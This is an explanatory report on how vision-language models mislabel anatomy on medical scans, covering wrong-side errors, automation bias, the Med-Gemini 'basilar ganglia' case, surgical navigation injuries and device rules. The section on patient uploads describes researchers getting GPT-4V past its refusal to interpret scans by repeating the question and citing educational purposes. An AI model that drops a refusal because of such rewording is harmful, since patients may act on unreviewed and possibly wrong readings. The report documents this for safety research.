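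In *Hallucination Filtering in Radiology Vision-Language Models Using Discrete Semantic Entropy*, Wienholt, Caselitz and colleagues (2025) studied a filter that rejects a question when a model's repeated answers disagree too much, as measured by entropy. They used 500 images with clinical questions from a public benchmark and 206 diagnostic radiology cases. The filter needs only a model's answers, so it also works with commercial models whose internal probabilities are hidden. However, it requires several runs per case and rejects some questions where the most common answer was right.

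If a filter repeats each question and rejects answers that change, how many answers it rejects and how many errors it catches depend on how stable the model is. In Sivri and colleagues' repeated test, ChatGPT-5 Plus was unstable in thinking mode, so the filter would reject many of its answers, some of them correct. SuperGrok 4 mostly failed on the same structures again, so the filter would have rejected few of its answers and caught few errors, unless the model gave a different wrong name each time.

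GPT-5's scores on the first version of RadLE also agreed substantially across three runs, with a mean kappa of 0.64, although it was right only 30% of the time. Most of that agreement must have been on cases it got wrong.

Asking several different models is a stronger check because they are less likely to share a random error, but they can still share a systematic one. In *Agentic retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability under model variability* (2026), 94% of the models chose the same wrong option on one radiology question. When the models could look up information first, 82% still chose it. A system that accepted any answer with at least 80% agreement would have accepted the wrong answer in both cases.

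Shared anatomical priors make different models likely to agree on wrong answers. Models trained on similar text and images learn the same typical anatomy, such as two kidneys and the usual order of wrist bones, so they may agree most strongly on errors that come from defaulting to it.

### Handing uncertain cases to a radiologist

A system that sends uncertain cases to a person can fail by answering when it should abstain or by abstaining when it could have answered. *Dissociating Answerability from Extraction in LLM Question Answering over Radiology Reports* (2026) measures both errors on written reports. The false-answer rate is the share of unanswerable questions that a model answers, and the over-abstention rate is the share of answerable questions that it declines. Neither rate is informative alone, because a model that declined everything would have a false-answer rate of 0% and an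 over-abstention rate of 100%.

Sabbaghziarani and colleagues report a measure close to the first rate. On their 70 photographs and noise images, the models abstained appropriately 37% to 75% of the time. Gemma-4-12B did best, but it was also among the most likely to invent a finding when it described an image in its own words. Five of the models answered every multiple-choice question and Gemma-4-12B answered 99.6%, so a hospital that relied on them to decline questions would have sent almost none to a radiologist.

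Under RadLE 2.0's scoring, abstaining helps a model when most of the cases it declines are ones it would have got wrong. A model that answers all 200 cases with full confidence and gets 120 right scores 400. Suppose it instead left 50 cases to a radiologist. If it would have got 40 of those wrong and 10 right, its score would rise to 700. If it chose the 50 at random, it would lose about 30 right answers and 20 wrong ones, and its score would fall to about 300.

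RadLE 2.0 also has a separate index for handover, which combines how reliable a model's own answers are, how many cases it handles alone, and how well it passes on the cases it is unsure about. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 did best on this index, ahead of Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3 Pro. It was not the most accurate model, so a hospital's choice would have depended on which measure it used.

A strict limit on errors can leave the software handling very few cases. When Xiang and colleagues used a stricter threshold, the surgical system confirmed few of the good videos.

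Handing uncertain cases to radiologists has worked better in breast cancer screening, with specialised software instead of a VLM. The Radiological Society of North America's *AI improves mammogram interpretation* describes a system that estimates both the probability of cancer and its own uncertainty. It decides alone only when it is certain, and two radiologists read the other mammograms. The best uncertainty measure was the entropy of the cancer probability for the most suspicious area, which is highest when that probability is 50%. Together, the system and radiologists found 6.6 cancers per 1,000 examinations and recalled 23.7 women per 1,000 for more tests, similar to the rates when two radiologists read every mammogram.

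This software answers one question about one kind of image, so researchers can check its uncertainty against many thousands of known outcomes. A general-purpose model that names any structure on any scan has no comparable record for most of the structures it names.

Radiologists may also struggle with the difficult cases they receive. The researcher Verboom told the radiology news site AuntMinnie (*Hybrid AI model shows success in breast cancer screening*) that radiologists also made more mistakes on the examinations for which the software's output was uncertain. This overlap may be smaller for anatomy, because a radiologist who can scroll through the whole scan could usually tell the left kidney from the right easily, even when a model with a single slice could not.

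Readers also need to be able to reject a model's wrong answer. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* describes a study by Song and colleagues in South Korea in which 10 readers assessed 100 chest imaging cases with help from language models. High model confidence was associated with correct decisions, so stated confidence was somewhat useful there. The researchers also suggest that expertise may protect readers from persuasive but wrong explanations. Patients and students are the least able to spot a misnamed structure, so they would have to rely most on the model's confidence.

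## How a wrong anatomical label can harm a patient

In May 2024, Google researchers published a paper on Med-Gemini, a medical adaptation of Gemini. It included examples of abnormalities that radiologists had missed on scans but the model had found. One was an "old left basilar ganglia infarct" on a head CT. An infarct is tissue that has died for lack of blood. The brain has basal ganglia, which help control movement, and a basilar artery, which supplies the brainstem, but no basilar ganglia.

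According to The Verge's *Google’s healthcare AI made up a body part* (2025), the neurologist Bryan Moore noticed the term and told Google and the paper's authors. Google changed "basilar" to "basal" in its blog post without announcing the correction. After Moore criticised this publicly, the company restored the original output and added a caption. The caption, quoted in InsideHook's *Google’s Medical AI Hallucinated a Nonexistent Part of the Brain*, calls "basilar" "a common mis-transcription" that Med-Gemini learned from its training data, and says the report's meaning is unchanged. The paper had more than 50 authors, and medical professionals reviewed it before publication, but it still contained the error in August 2025.

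Tangermann writes in *Doctors Horrified After Google's Healthcare AI Makes Up a Body Part* that the error went uncaught for over a year. This is probably wrong, because The Verge, which spoke to Moore, reports that he found the error early on, while the authors were promoting the paper.

Maulin Shah, chief medical information officer at the hospital group Providence, told The Verge that such errors are "super dangerous" and that he doesn't trust staff to catch them all. Doctors typically treat a stroke in the basal ganglia very differently from one in the area that the basilar artery supplies. Michael Pencina of Duke Health thought the error was much more likely to be a hallucination than a typo.

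Google's explanation is plausible, because a frequent slip in the training reports could produce this output. But a model also learns a wrong anatomical name this way, so the explanation doesn't make the error harmless. Google is probably right that the meaning was still clear in this case. The basilar artery is a single midline vessel, so "left" and "ganglia" both indicate the basal ganglia.

A name that doesn't exist is also relatively easy to catch, because it won't be in any list of anatomical terms. If Med-Gemini had written "right basal ganglia" instead, the term would have been valid, and a reader could have found the error only by looking at the scan.

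### From a draft report to the wrong side of the body

Suppose a VLM drafts a CT report that places a tumour in the left kidney when it is in the right kidney. Several people would have to miss the error before a surgeon operated on the wrong side.

| Step | How the error could survive | Available check |
|---|---|---|
| The model drafts the report | It confuses the patient's left with the viewer's | Software that compares the positions of detected organs, where a hospital has it |
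| A radiologist edits and signs it | The radiologist corrects the wording but not the side | The scan and its side letters |
| The department files it | The wrong side appears consistently throughout | Software that looks for contradictions in the text |
| Another doctor plans the operation | The doctor copies the side from the report | The scan, earlier reports and the patient's symptoms |
| The surgical team prepares | The consent form and skin mark follow the plan | A time-out, when the team pauses to confirm the patient, procedure and site |

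These checks are not fully independent. A time-out can reveal that the team is about to depart from the plan, but if the plan names the wrong side, the consent form, skin mark and operating list will probably all repeat the error. Someone then has to look at the scan again or notice that the patient's pain is on the other side, and kidney tumours often cause no pain.

An error can also spread once it is in the patient's record. Shah described a case in which someone entered a positive cancer result as negative. An AI tool that read the notes then kept repeating the wrong result and basing decisions on it.

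### Side errors made without AI

Radiologists also confuse left and right. *Detecting Laterality Errors in Combined Radiographic Studies* (2025) found side errors in 1.20% of 10,000 radiograph reports from three hospitals in Taiwan, all for examinations whose order named a side. The rate was 1.47% in reports that combined several examinations and 0.57% in the others. A radiologist counted only errors that were clear from the order and the text, such as a right shin fracture in a report on a left knee, so the true rate may be higher.

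*Process improvement for reducing side discrepancies in radiology reports* found a much lower rate of 0.07%, or 33 errors in 47,876 reports. The two sets of reports differ, but the counting method probably matters too. Sangwaiya, who studied side errors that radiologists had already identified, told Medical Xpress (*Side discrepancy errors in radiology reports rare but often clinically significant*, 2009) that such records may understate the frequency of medical errors by a factor of 20 or more.

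Simple measures can reduce side errors. In the study with 33 errors, there were about 2.5 a week before the radiologists were trained on the problem and seven in the two weeks after, so training alone had no visible benefit. The department then set its dictation software to print LEFT and RIGHT in capitals, and the errors declined. Reviewers also correct many side errors before a report is final. In *Revealing the most common reporting errors through data mining*, "right" and "left" were among the four words that reviewers changed most often in trainees' drafts.

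These rates give only a rough standard for AI, because drawing a box and writing a report are different tasks. GPT-5.5 made no side swaps in 56 box-drawing requests, but it would need about 250 without a swap to show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher than the 1.20% in the Taiwanese reports. GPT-5.1 usually chose the wrong side, which is clearly far worse than radiologists.

Most side errors in reports never lead to a wrong-side procedure, but such procedures do occur. The Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals in the United States, received reports of 127 wrong surgeries in 2024, according to its *Sentinel Event Data 2024 Annual Review* (2025). Of these, 86 were at the wrong site, including 48 on the wrong side. A third of the wrong-side cases were nerve blocks or injections for pain. None of the wrong surgeries caused a death, but 51% led to severe temporary harm and 36%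 to severe permanent harm. Hospitals report these events voluntarily, so the true frequency cannot be calculated from these figures.

Failure to follow policies (12%) and missing or incomplete time-outs (10%) were among the most common contributing factors. Incomplete information in the electronic record accounted for 2%, and a wrong imaging report is not among the ten factors listed. Most wrong-side procedures therefore seem to start from a correct plan that the team fails to follow. Errors in reports are probably a minor cause at present, but they are the errors a time-out is least likely to catch.

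England has similar figures. NHS England's *Never Events framework consultation 2024* gives a provisional count of 403 "never events", serious incidents that hospitals should be able to prevent, for April 2025 to March 2026. Of these, 166 were cases of wrong-site surgery and 16 involved misplaced feeding tubes. In eight of the feeding-tube cases, staff had misinterpreted an X-ray, so a misread position on an X-ray can affect a patient even when no AI is involved.

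### Software that checks the report

Language models can also find errors that people make. *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined 95,582 reports from a hospital in Kunming, China. Senior radiologists had already reviewed all of them, but 4.6% contained an error visible from the text alone. On 300 reports with known errors, the general-purpose model Qwen3 correctly classified 96% of the errors, compared with 45% to 67% for three radiologists, who worked without the scans they would normally have. Qwen3 also did well on left-right confusion, with an F1 score of 0.94 in the full set.

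False alarms are a bigger problem when real errors are rare. In the Taiwanese study, GPT-4o found 88.9% of the side errors in reports from a hospital that the developers had not used to build their system, but only 21.9% of its warnings were correct. A radiologist would have to dismiss between three and four false alarms for each real error found. Combining GPT-4o with fixed rules about which body parts belong to which examination raised the share of correct warnings to 69.6% without reducing the number of errors found. On artificial data with many more errors, 97.9% of GPT-4o's warnings were correct, so a test on that data alone would not have revealed the problem.

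Both of these systems read only text. If a VLM's draft wrongly places the tumour in the left kidney in both the findings and the conclusion, the text contains no contradiction for them to detect. Comparing a report with the doctor's order works for a knee radiograph, where the order names the side, but usually not for an abdominal CT.

A checker that uses the image can still miss a wrong side. *Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports* (Cheng, Wen and Lu, 2026) describes a checker that gives a language model the report and nine scores from an image classifier, each for one type of abnormality. The scores don't include a side, so a report that describes fluid around the wrong lung would pass. The image file may not record the side properly either. AuntMinnie's *AI algorithm could reduce wrong-side medical mistakes* (2019) reported that up to half of the 500,000 radiographs made each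 year at Georgetown University lacked properly recorded side data.

Better drafts would reduce the need for such checks. In *Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation*, Baba, Kishikawa and Kodera (2026) trained separate copies of MedGemma to describe the left, right and centre of a chest radiograph, and a fourth to combine their descriptions. They report that this made the drafts more consistent about left and right.

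### What readers do with wrong AI output

The radiologist's signature is the main safeguard in this process, but it works less well if the radiologist trusts the draft too much. This is automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's output despite evidence against it.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. With each mammogram, the radiologists saw a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI system. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

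| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The effect is very large, but these figures may overstate the damage from wrong advice because they compare wrong suggestions with right ones, which may have helped. Comparing readers' answers after wrong suggestions with the same readers' unaided answers would measure the damage more directly.

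*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a 2025 study of radiographs, compared the effects of correct and incorrect AI feedback. Participants gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's decision and a map of the regions that influenced it, and could then change their answer. When the AI was right, their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points. When it was wrong, their accuracy fell by 4.8 points overall and by 9.6 points among students.

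On these figures, help from an AI that is right with probability *p* changes average accuracy by

13.4*p* − 4.8(1 − *p*)

points, which is positive whenever *p* is above about 26%. For students, who gained 13.0 points from correct output, the threshold is about 42%. An AI that was wrong half the time would therefore still raise average accuracy, provided that people trusted it as much as they did in the study. The average gain is no help to the patients whose readers gave up a correct answer for a wrong one.

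A language model's output can have a similar effect. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 simulation, radiology residents assessed breast imaging cases using cancer risk estimates written by ChatGPT-4 Turbo. They chose the right management in 84.0% of assessments when the estimate was correct and in 67.3% when it was deliberately wrong. Diagnostic accuracy fell mostly among early-stage residents and stayed about the same among advanced residents.

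Warnings and labels may not stop clinicians from following wrong AI advice. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* cites a chest radiograph experiment in which clinicians followed incorrect AI advice even after being told the system was unreliable. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises another experiment, in which people wrote all the advice but the researchers labelled some of it as AI-generated. Inaccurate advice lowered participants' accuracy under either label. The errors may therefore come less from trust in computers than from seeing somebody else's answer first.

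The strongest counter-evidence comes from pathology. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which pathologists adopted a wrong AI answer and lost accuracy in only 12 observations, or 0.2%. This is reassuring about that system, which improved accuracy overall, but the 0.2% is a share of all observations, including those where the AI was right. If the AI had been wrong in 5% of observations, for example, it would have misled pathologists in about 1 in 25 of those cases. The low figure also depends on the accuracy of specialised software, which a general-purpose model may not match.

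None of these experiments tested wrong anatomical labels. Readers may accept a wrong side less often than a wrong cancer rating, because they can check the side in a few seconds. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes that people defer more when an answer is harder to verify. But people may stop checking drafts that are usually correct, even when the check is quick.

Radiology Business' *Radiologists see significant reduction in reading times with AI-generated reports* describes a study in which five radiologists used AI drafts for 756 chest radiographs and approved more of them unchanged over time. The researchers took this as a sign of growing confidence, but unless the later drafts were better, it could equally be a sign of less careful checking.

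The most direct test would insert wrong-side errors into complete draft reports. *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (2024) used a similar design, with one to three deliberate errors of various kinds in half of the drafts. It had only three readers, too few to estimate how often a particular error, such as a wrong side, would remain in the final report.

### A wrong structure named during surgery

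A surgeon has less time to check a label during an operation than a doctor has to check one in a report. Suppose software labels the common bile duct as the cystic duct on the surgeon's screen. The surgeon can compare the label with the live view and check the critical view of safety before cutting. Other people in the room can object, but they see the same picture and label. Once the surgeon cuts the duct, the team can only recognise and repair the injury.

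The closest reported cases involve the TruDi Navigation System, which shows sinus surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced in 2021 that it had added machine learning to TruDi to identify anatomy and calculate a path between two points. A Reuters investigation, published in Tuoi Tre News as *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), found that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had received eight reports of malfunctions or injuries in about three years before the change and at least 100 in about four years after it.

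According to these reports, at least 10 people were injured, mostly when the system allegedly showed surgeons the wrong position for their instruments. One surgeon punctured the base of a patient's skull. Two other patients had strokes after damage to a major artery, and both have sued, alleging that the AI contributed. Acclarent denies the allegations and says it distributed the system but did not design or make it. Acclarent's current owner says there is no credible evidence of a causal link.

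The increase in reports is inconclusive because Reuters does not say how many operations used the system before and after the change, so the rates cannot be compared. The FDA also warns that its reports can be incomplete or duplicated and do not establish causes. TruDi is a task-specific device, not a VLM, and the alleged errors concern the position of instruments rather than the names of structures. The cases still show why a wrong position on a screen is a serious hazard in surgery, whatever produced it. One plaintiff's lawyer told a judge that, according to the surgeon's records, the surgeon "had no idea he was anywhere near the carotid artery".

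### Scans that patients upload

Patients who upload a scan to a chatbot have the fewest checks on the answer they get. They may upload a screenshot or a photo of one slice, without the orientation data or the neighbouring slices. The upload can also fail, and models have described scans that they never received. No radiologist reviews the model's fluent answer before the patient reads it and decides what to do.

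Refusals by AI models to interpret scans have been easy to get around. When Huppertz and colleagues tested GPT-4V in late 2023 and early 2024, it refused to interpret the image in 116 of 412 conversations. They repeated the question, adding if necessary that it was for educational purposes, and GPT-4V then gave a diagnosis every time. It named the wrong body region in 43 of the 412 responses, and in one case it mistook a coronal CT image of a healthy woman for a picture of a foot.

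The wording of the question can also change the answer. Judy Gichoya, a radiologist at Emory University, showed The Verge an example with MedGemma. The model correctly identified the problem on a rib radiograph when the prompt included the patient's age and sex, but described a normal adult chest when asked only what it saw. Many patients would probably ask the simpler question. Newer models are more accurate, but several of those tested on RadLE 2.0 still gave wrong diagnoses with high confidence.

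The harm from a wrong answer depends on what the patient does next. If the patient takes the answer to a doctor, the doctor can check it against the scan and the official report. But if the model describes an abnormal structure as a normal one nearby, for instance, the patient might be falsely reassured and cancel an appointment where a doctor could have caught the error.

A chatbot that names the wrong side could also weaken a later check. Surgical staff often ask patients to confirm which side the operation is on, and a patient who has learned the wrong side from a chatbot could confirm an error in the plan instead of correcting it. This is a guess, and there seem to be no published cases.

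The number of people at risk is unknown. CBS News' *ChatGPT now has a space for sharing medical records. Should you?* reports that hundreds of millions of people ask ChatGPT for health advice every week. Most of these questions probably involve only text, and there appears to be no public count of how many people upload scans.

### Terms of use and device rules

Developers have long warned against using their models to read scans. In its 2023 system card for GPT-4V, a document on the model's abilities and risks, OpenAI described the model's performance in medical imaging as imperfect and said it did not consider the model fit for any medical function. OpenAI and Anthropic still give similar warnings in their technical documentation. OpenAI's October 2025 usage policy also barred tailored medical advice without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional.

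In July 2026, OpenAI introduced Health in ChatGPT, a dedicated space where users can share their medical records. Patients who use it are unlikely to see a warning in documentation for software developers.

In both the US and the EU, whether software is a medical device depends mainly on the purpose its maker intends. Software sold to detect fractures on radiographs is a device, but a model offered for writing, coding and general questions usually isn't, even if some customers use it to read radiographs. If another company builds a scan-reading product on that model and markets it for diagnosis, that company generally takes on the legal duties of a device maker.

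The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that supports clinical decisions from US medical device rules, but not software that analyses medical images. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017, software that provides information for diagnosis or treatment generally falls into class IIa or higher, so an independent body has to assess it before sale. The class rises with the harm a wrong decision could cause. Neither set of rules easily covers a patient who uploads a CT slice to a general chatbot, because both apply to products and their makers rather than to private use.

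FDA authorisation of a device is a weaker guarantee than many patients might assume. The FDA has authorised at least 1,357 devices that use AI, and Reuters reports that most AI devices don't have to be tested on patients. Makers can instead point to similar products that the agency authorised earlier, including products without AI. The FDA unit that specialises in AI for medical imaging lost about 15 of its 40 scientists in early 2025. Former staff said the losses made problems easier to miss, while the US health department said it still applied the same rigorous standards.

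### Heavy workloads and human error

The first argument for using AI is that current care already involves errors and delays. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* cites an estimate that diagnostic errors of all kinds kill or permanently disable over half a million people a year in the US. Wang and colleagues write that radiology departments in China's largest hospitals produce more than 10,000 reports a day, and that a senior radiologist there reviews over 100. Tired radiologists can also type "left" when they mean "right".

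AI drafts have saved time in live practice. Physics World describes a study of 23,960 radiographs in which drafts cut the average reporting time from 189.2 to 159.8 seconds, or 15.5%. Radiologists later had to correct 17 reports written with AI help and 16 written without it. *GenAI Boosts Radiology Reporting Efficiency* gives the correction rates as 0.14% and 0.13%, and says radiologists also rated 800 of the reports without knowing which had involved AI.

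This is better evidence about ordinary use than experiments with deliberately wrong suggestions, because the errors occurred at their natural rate. But there were so few corrections that the drafts could have halved or doubled the error rate without a detectable difference. Corrections also include only the errors that someone noticed, and a radiologist who overlooked a wrong side while signing the report might never have found it.

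Support for AI-drafted reports does not extend to replacing radiologists. ReachMD's *Clinical Validation Of Generative AI For Chest Radiograph Reporting* (2026) describes a study in which 88.4% of AI reports on chest radiographs were acceptable by the standard criterion, similar to radiologists' reports. But the AI reports needed revision more often, and most of the chest radiologists surveyed did not consider them reliable enough to replace their own.

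How a model's answer is used matters as much as its error rate. Where patients wait weeks for a radiologist, a model that correctly detects a collapsed lung but names the wrong side could still help staff decide whom to see first. The same answer would be dangerous if a doctor used it to choose where to insert a chest tube.

### Injuries, errors and hazards on record

Events that people describe as harm from medical AI range from actual injuries to possibilities that nobody has observed:

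| Event | Status | Type of system |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong-side procedures reported in the US in 2024 | Documented, many with severe injury | No AI identified as a cause |
| Strokes and other injuries in operations with TruDi | Reported injuries, with the role of AI in dispute | Task-specific device |
| Fetal body parts allegedly mislabelled by Sonio Detect | Alleged error, no injury reported | Task-specific ultrasound software |
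| "Basilar ganglia" in Google's paper | Documented error, no known injury | Medical adaptation of a general-purpose model |
| Wrong side in a VLM's draft that leads to a procedure | Inferred hazard | General-purpose or medical VLM |
| Patient who acts on a chatbot's misnamed anatomy | Inferred hazard | General-purpose model |

The Sonio Detect case comes from a complaint to the FDA that the software assigned fetal structures to the wrong body parts. Samsung Medison, which owns Sonio Detect, says the complaint does not indicate a safety issue.

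There appears to be no published case of a patient being injured because a general-purpose model misnamed anatomy on a scan. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1164* lists patients among those harmed by the "basilar ganglia" error, but describes them only as people whose care "could be affected". The entry's automatic classification also records the error as occurring after deployment, although the example came from a research paper.

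The lack of a known case is only weak evidence that such injuries don't happen. The FDA collects reports about medical devices, and a general-purpose chatbot usually isn't one, so a doctor who suspected that a chatbot's answer had harmed a patient would have no obvious way to report it. The patient may never mention the chatbot. When a model drafts a hospital report, the radiologist signs it, and unless someone has kept the draft, an investigator can't tell whether the model or the radiologist wrote the wrong side.
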